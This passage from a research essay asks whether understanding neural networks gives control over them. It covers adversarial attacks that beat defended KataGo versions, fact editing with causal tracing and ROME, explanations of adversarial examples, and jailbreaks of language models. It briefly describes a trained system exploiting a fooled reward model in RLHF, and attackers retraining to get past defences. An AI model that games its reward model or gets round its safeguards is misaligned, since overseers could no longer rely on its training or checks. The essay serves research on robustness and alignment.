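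Training on ring positions stopped the original attacker from winning. With moderate search, the program from the nine rounds usually beat every attacker it had trained against. The real test was to train a new attacker against the finished program. In the table, "search" is the number of times the program uses its network's evaluation before a move. For KataGo, 64 is enough for superhuman play.

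| Defended program | Search | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
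| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. All the attackers in the table exploited ring-shaped groups. The variations look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to handle, but what the programs learned from one variation carried over poorly to the next. The team also found an unrelated blind spot, which let an attacker win 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a search level of 512.

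The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and more search often helped. But the attacker that won 81% of its games still needed less than 5% of the computation used to build the version of KataGo it beat.

The blind spot remained when a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, which is evidence against convolution as the cause. The new program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely have a reason to learn about these positions. They did not test this by training a program in another way.

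Researchers can therefore describe the positions the network gets wrong, but they haven't established what change in training would prevent the mistake. By Woodward's standard, even a good description like this explains the failure poorly. The case shows that people can know exactly what a network gets wrong and still be unable to fix it. It is weaker evidence that knowing the cause wouldn't be enough to fix it.

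Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by the team that found the weakness, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44% against a purely convolutional network to 23.91% against the mixed one. Ju and colleagues did not report training a new attacker against their network, which matters because Tseng's team found it easy to defend against any fixed attack.

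Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

### Changing a fact without locating it

Language models learn many facts, such as that Paris is in France. To change one without retraining the whole model, it seems sensible to find where the model stores it and edit the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located facts with a method called causal tracing:

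1. Give the model a prompt that ends just before the answer, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises again, those layers carry information about the fact.

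The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring some layers recovers. If the probability rose to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5.

The team then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer for each of 652 facts, editing one layer at a time in nine different layers. If a fact's location mattered for editing, edits should have worked best in layers with large tracing effects. But the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, success was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

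In this test, the choice of layer could explain little of the variation in editing success, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change in every layer tried except the last. The team therefore tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, but adding the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

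Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information passes through, which may not be the best place to edit. They still see value in tracing, which helped show that the model's processing of the last word of a subject's name matters for recalling facts, and ROME works better there than at other words. They warn that their results cover only short English prompts and fairly small models.

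Researchers often make the opposite inference, treating a successful edit as evidence of where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025) examined this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They computed the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located.

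The relationship also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference between them. These correlations compare whole layers, while Hase's team compared individual facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that tracing a particular fact helps anyone edit it.

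People can reliably edit a fact in a neural network, at least on short prompts, without knowing which layer holds it, although that knowledge had seemed necessary. They don't need it because an edit to almost any layer can work.

### Averages, opponents and single settings

These cases differ from one another, and from image classification, in what counts as success and in what people have to get right.

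| Case | What counts as success | Opponent | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP | Low average loss | None | A few settings for each kind of layer |
| Fact editing | High average success on test prompts | None | The weights in one of many suitable layers |
| Go | No reliable way to beat the program | Retrains after each defence | Every position an attacker can reach |
| Image classifiers | The right label under the worst allowed change | Designs a change for each picture | Every picture within the budget |

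Small errors matter much less when success is measured by an average than when an opponent can exploit them. In Kalra and Barkeshli's model, the extra loss near the best learning rate grows with the square of the error (measured in doublings of the rate). Halving the error cuts the extra loss to a quarter, so an approximate theory is good enough. If a Go program misjudges a type of position that occurs in one ordinary game in a thousand, it would lose at most 0.1% of its games against ordinary opponents because of that mistake. A theory that ignored the mistake would predict those results almost perfectly. But an opponent who can create that position in every game could win nearly all of them.

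This limits what learning mechanics can offer, since Simon and colleagues aim to predict average behaviour accurately. They also expect the theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and an attacker looks for special cases. Predictions of averages can still be useful for robustness, as with the scaling law for CIFAR-10.

The effect of an adaptive opponent is clearest in Go, where the program can stay the same while the opponent changes. KataGo trained on ring positions did not lose to the original attacker, but the December 2023 version lost 65% of its games to a retrained attacker. Researchers understood the weakness equally well in both matches, so a lack of understanding can't explain the difference. Defences against adversarial examples have often failed in the same way, stopping the attacks their designers tried but not later ones.

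A single setting is also much easier to check than a property that must hold for every input. An engineer can test a learning rate by training a network and measuring the loss, but Go has too many positions to test a program in all of them.

The three differences mostly occur together, so these cases can't show how much each one matters. Fact editing could even move to the other group if success meant that no prompt could bring back the old answer. Someone would then have to search for such prompts, and a high average score on ordinary prompts would be weak evidence that none exist.

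## Does the record show that understanding fails to yield control?

The case against expecting control from a theory of neural networks rests on four claims: researchers have substantially explained adversarial examples, robust models have not followed, such models would have followed if understanding gave control, and other failures of neural networks will follow the same pattern. Each claim is partly true, but together they don't establish the conclusion. The explanation that best meets Woodward's standard, a shortage of data and computation, has also led to the largest improvements in the networks.

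### Do researchers understand adversarial examples?

There is a good case that the explanations do yield control, at least in simple models. Tanay and Griffin made a linear classifier fragile by changing only its tolerance for training errors. For the task of classifying points on two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues could use the error rate and the dimension alone to predict how close the nearest error would be. Ilyas and colleagues got a less fragile network by changing the training pictures but not the training method.

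Yet according to recent papers, the question is still open. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that there was no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Salvatore and colleagues wrote much the same in March 2026. In July 2026, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* listed several candidate explanations: the shape of decision boundaries, non-robust features, local linearity, layers that stretch some directions too much, and gradients that are too large or too noisy. It then proposed another, the directions that a network's inner layers shrink the most.

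People who propose a new explanation have a reason to call the old ones inadequate, so these statements are only weak evidence. Adversarial examples could also have several causes at once. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perturbations that change fragile but predictive features from "bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

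To tell them apart, they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. They ran these networks on each picture before and after an attack on the original network, measured how far the average answer moved, and divided that by the usual distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means the other networks also classify the picture as a different object, so the attack has changed features they share, while a result near 0 indicates a bug.

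As a check, they used Nakkiran's method to build attacks that don't transfer, then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures slightly, as in training. About 86% of these pictures went back to their original label, while pictures attacked with ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95% of the time.

Many successful attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were bugs when the perturbation budget was very small, but most changed shared features when it was larger. Adversarial training protected against bugs, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255, four times the usual one, to substantially change an adversarially trained network's features. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that still work well after a slight change, protected mainly against bugs.

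The measure also showed that the "robust" training images of Ilyas and colleagues still contain non-robust features. That would explain why, when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, ordinary training on such images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

This is progress, because it begins to show how much each cause matters and when. But if every network of the same design has the same flaw, the four extra networks will share it, and the measure will wrongly count the flaw as a feature of the data.

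### What a sufficient explanation would have to predict

Someone who hopes that understanding will bring control can explain away every failed defence by saying that researchers didn't yet understand the problem. If that explanation is always available, no evidence can count against the hope, so we have to decide in advance what a sufficient explanation would predict.

Gorton and Lewis list six facts that an explanation should cover:

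- Almost all neural networks have adversarial examples.
- The perturbations look like noise.
- Attacks transfer between networks.
- Adversarial training is expensive and lowers clean accuracy.
- Robust networks are easier to interpret.
- A network can learn to classify normal pictures from attacked pictures with wrong labels.

They argue that superposition can account for all six. That is a reasonable minimum, but researchers had reported all of these facts by 2019, and it is much easier to fit an explanation to known results than to predict new ones. A sufficient explanation should also pass tests whose results nobody knows yet:

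1. It should predict a network's robust accuracy to within a few percentage points from measurements that don't involve attacking it. This should work for designs and datasets that played no part in developing the explanation.
2. It should predict which test pictures an attacker can alter successfully, and which wrong labels will be easiest to produce.
3. It should predict how much robustness will change when someone alters the proposed cause in a full-size network and keeps everything else the same.
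4. It should predict how the same network will cope with rotations, colour shifts and patches.

An explanation must also be able to pass the third test by correctly predicting that an alteration will make the network more fragile. For example, a team could crowd more features into every layer and check whether robust accuracy falls by the predicted amount, which would demonstrate understanding without improving the network. If the alteration had to make the network more robust, only an explanation that had already given some control could pass, and "understanding gives control" would be true by definition.

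No current explanation passes all four tests. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues comes closest on the first test, with a prediction accurate to within a point for their largest network. But they derived the law by attacking other networks of the same family, and it covers only adversarially trained networks. Superposition predicts vulnerability well in toy networks, but Gorton and Lewis have no way to change superposition in real ones, and reducing the overlaps in the last layer of a vision transformer hardly helped. Salvatore and colleagues correctly predicted that robust networks would have class regions of lower dimension, but they did not change the dimension themselves.

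By this standard, researchers have explained parts of the vulnerability but not how much each part contributes in a full-size network, so the claim that they have "substantially explained" it is premature. The hope that understanding will yield control could still be refuted if an explanation passed these tests and gave no reason to think that robustness must be impractical, yet a decade later nobody had built a practical robust classifier.

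### How much control researchers already have

Nicholas Carlini is a security researcher who has helped break many published defences. In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that his field had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and had made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do.

Carlini showed them a defence that a leading security conference had published that year. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%, but when he ran its designers' own attack on some of the test pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, so he changed one character of the code to make the attack push in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

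Carlini also plotted the best CIFAR-10 results over time. Someone looking at the trend in 2020 might have expected about 90% robust accuracy by 2024, but the best network that year reached only 73.7%.

Even so, 73.7% is far above the 0% of an ordinary network. Adversarial training gives people partial control, but it requires more computation and lowers clean accuracy. The research institute FAR.AI calls these drawbacks a "robustness tax" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

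Whether partial control is enough depends on how the system is used. An app that sorts holiday photographs could tolerate failing on a quarter of deliberately altered pictures, but an airport scanner could not. FAR.AI would consider robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would tolerate, for example, an attacker always being able to trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade. A system could meet that standard and still make mistakes no person would.

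The claim that robust models have not followed is true if "robust" means as reliable as a person, but a decade of work has given people more control than they had in 2013.

### Would understanding have led to robust models?

If understanding leads to control anywhere in deep learning, it should have done so with adversarial examples. The goal is clear, the experiments need few resources, and thousands of researchers have worked on the problem. Faults are also unusually easy to find. Carlini points out that anyone who can train a network using gradients can attack it the same way, whereas people have to look for many of the bugs in ordinary software one by one.

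But an explanation can be correct without leading to a usable remedy. It may show that removing the cause takes a lot of resources, as removing superposition would. In that case, the lack of a robust network built with modest resources would support the explanation.

An explanation may also show that errors exist without showing how to remove them. The theorems on concentration of measure, for example, do not show how to train a network that makes fewer errors.

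Alternatively, most of the effort may have had little to do with explanations. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) largely blame the lack of progress on researchers who pursued benchmark scores without testing their defences rigorously. They note that later attacks broke more than 50 defences published at leading venues. If most of these defences were improvised, their failure is weak evidence of what a good explanation can achieve.

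This is only part of the answer, because some remedies came from explanations but still achieved little. Goodfellow and colleagues tried less linear units, Tanay and Griffin tried stronger regularisation, and other teams moved each picture back to the data manifold. None made models nearly as robust as adversarial training did. The explanations may have been wrong or incomplete, or the remedies may have changed the cause too little.

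The dates help to show whether theory led to the methods that did work:

| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | The linear explanation, with a fast attack and a training method based on it |
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial training with PGD, the basis of later robust networks |
| April 2018 | Schmidt and colleagues | A theory that robustness needs more training examples |
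| May 2019 | Ilyas and colleagues | The non-robust features explanation, which suggests why adversarial training works |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | A proof that the extra examples don't need labels, and a more robust network trained on them |

Adversarial training drew on theory, but not on a correct explanation of why adversarial examples exist. The linear explanation led to attacks fast enough to use in training, although later evidence counted against the explanation. Mądry and colleagues then built their method from a precise statement of the goal. The features explanation came two years later and did not improve the method.

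In the case of data, theory came before practice. Thirteen months after Schmidt and colleagues published their result, Carmon and colleagues used it to build a better network. Ludwig Schmidt worked on both papers. Salvatore and colleagues also link the later success of synthetic images to this theory.

Researchers might have added more data anyway, since that improves almost everything in deep learning. But the theory predicted that more images would keep improving robustness after clean accuracy had levelled off, which researchers could not have taken for granted.

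So trial and error produced much of the basic method, and theory helped produce the largest improvement to it. When people could change the cause that an explanation proposed, changing it helped. This counts against the claim that understanding fails to yield control, although the improvement has taken a lot of resources and is still far from complete.

### Do adversarial examples stand for other failures?

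Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment. In both cases, people try to teach a machine, mostly through examples, something they can do but can't fully write down, such as recognising a cat or judging whether an action is good. The machine learns to match their judgments on ordinary inputs, but a deliberate search can find rare inputs on which it goes badly wrong. If researchers can't fix this for small photographs, it is hard to see why fixing it for human values would be easier.

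In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis drew a more hopeful lesson. He recalled a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

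Davis thought newer evidence favoured Christiano. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had trained ImageNet classifiers against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. These attacks also changed what people reported seeing when they looked at a picture for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of size 30 had no effect on people. Davis thought this suggested that robust networks see roughly what people see, and that better methods might eventually remove the squiggles.

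The results since 2018 don't clearly favour either side. Robustness has improved with larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues think it would take far more computation than anyone has to match human robustness, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody would have a competitive method free of squiggles by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning. Several companies are now openly trying to do that, and no such method exists.

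People who replied to Davis doubted that success with images would carry over to alignment. One argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms. It also requires a list of allowed attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. If the attacker is a very capable AI system searching for the best plan, nobody can list everything it might try, and people may misjudge strange plans.

Another commenter doubted that many useful categories have boundaries smooth enough for a robust classifier. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business makes a profit. Someone replied that profitability is still a fact about each plan, so the tools are at fault for failing to learn it. That may be right, but people can't reliably predict profits either. Human vision shows that robust classification is possible for photographs, but there is no such evidence for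 business plans.

The comparison is more useful when limited to systems in which something searches for a network's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this distinction. Many proposals for aligning a powerful AI system use a second model, called a helper, to train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the main system learns to give answers that the helper rates highly. If the helper mistakenly rates some bad answers highly, training rewards the main system for finding them, even if nobody intended an attack.

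FAR.AI rated this risk as high for reinforcement learning from human feedback and for methods where AI systems debate in front of a judge. It rated the risk as low to medium for systems that only imitate people and for tools that inspect a finished model without helping to train it. The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound, since a rare mistake matters much more when training pushes the main system towards it.

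This also suggests a way to have control without fixing the vulnerability. FAR.AI was most interested in "fault-tolerant" methods, which would still work if the helper could be fooled, for instance by steering training away from inputs that might fool it. Carlini similarly told alignment researchers to avoid any plan that would require them to solve adversarial examples.

Another view is that adversarial examples matter because they prove that a kind of problem exists. Carlini says that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, but that the possibility of doing so points to something fundamental about machine learning. Catherine Olsson's 2019 post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, draws a related distinction. Imperceptible changes to pictures can be an important research puzzle even if no criminal would use them.

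If adversarial examples are useful mainly as proof that such failures exist, they can't support a claim about neural networks in general. One example is enough to show that a network can perform very well on average and still have failures that are hard to remove, but not that most failures are like this. The learning rates that μP helps to set are one counterexample. A commenter on Olsson's post also questioned the relevance of adversarial examples to alignment. The usual worry there is that a system will pursue an imperfect measure of what people want, and the commenter had seen little more than "handwaving" to connect this with small changes to pictures.

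### When nobody can define success

Language models are the most important test of whether the pattern extends beyond images. People have found many ways to word a request so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is worse than the one with images in almost every respect, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

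An attack on a language model usually counts as successful if the model gives a "harmful" answer, but harm, unlike a wrong label, has no formal definition. The size of the change to the prompt has no natural limit either, because developers want the model to refuse harmful requests however they are worded. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can make mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. A defence that blocks every answer the judge would call harmful gets a perfect score but may still be a poor defence. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so one team often can't repeat another's test.

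Schwinn and colleagues point out that researchers have also lost a useful way to check their attacks. If an image classifier seems to survive an attack that can change the image without limit, the attack must be faulty, but the same inference doesn't hold for a language model. As of early 2025, even unrestricted automated attacks often failed against language models with no added defence, so surviving an attack was poor evidence of robustness.

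They recommend narrower problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase. An attacker then knows that success is possible, and nobody needs a judge to tell whether an attack succeeded. They concede that simple tasks like this may have little to do with how people attack real systems.

There are also reasons to expect language models to be easier to protect. A separate program can read a request and its answer and block anything dangerous, whereas an image classifier returns only a label, which gives little sign that something is wrong. Rando and colleagues discuss another suggestion, that some goals are simpler than classification. A classifier must label real guacamole as guacamole and never give that label to a cat, but a language model could be required never to explain how to build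 a bomb, whatever the context. They reply that "never" is still hard to define and to test.

These papers give good reasons to expect slow progress with language models. They are weaker evidence that understanding doesn't bring control, because the obstacles they describe are unclear goals and unreliable tests. Nobody has developed a well-tested explanation of these failures and then found it useless.

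### What to expect if each reading is right

At least four readings fit the history of adversarial examples reasonably well, but they lead to different expectations for the coming years.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding doesn't bring control | An explanation passes the tests above, but no affordable remedy follows and nothing in the explanation accounts for this | A new explanation soon leads to a cheap, robust classifier |
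| Researchers don't yet understand the main cause | Current explanations keep failing the tests, and one that passes leads to a much cheaper training method | An explanation passes, but years go by without a remedy |
| The cause is known but expensive to remove | Robust accuracy rises slowly, by about 1.5 points for every fourfold increase in computation | A large improvement with no extra computation and no loss of ordinary accuracy |
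| Researchers pursued the wrong goals and tested badly | Clear goals and strict tests speed up progress, even without new theory | Progress stays slow under strict tests |

There is already evidence against the last of these, at least for images. AutoAttack and RobustBench gave the field strict, shared tests in 2020, and progress on CIFAR-10 then slowed. The slowdown also appears among networks that survived re-testing, so the many false claims that better tests exposed can't account for it.

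Recent results best fit the view that robustness requires a lot of data and computation, since nearly all the gains have come from more data, larger networks and longer training. Further results could still refute this view. The efficiency of Wu and colleagues' vision transformer was a small surprise, and a few larger ones would suggest that researchers had been missing something about the cause of adversarial examples.

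In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. The forecast covers all kinds of AI systems and uses FAR.AI's own looser definition of "solved", so it can't show which reading is right.

An experiment based on the theory of Salvatore and colleagues could help show whether the obstacle is understanding or computation. They argue that training can change the dimension of a network's class regions, but not the number of pixels or the variety of photographs. A team could train a network to have class regions of much lower dimension, without just making it less confident, and then attack it. If the network was robust and took little computation to train, the obstacle would have been a missing piece of understanding. If it was robust but took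 enormous amounts of computation, the obstacle would be the computation. If the dimension fell but the network was as easy to fool as before, the theory would be wrong and the cause would still be unknown.
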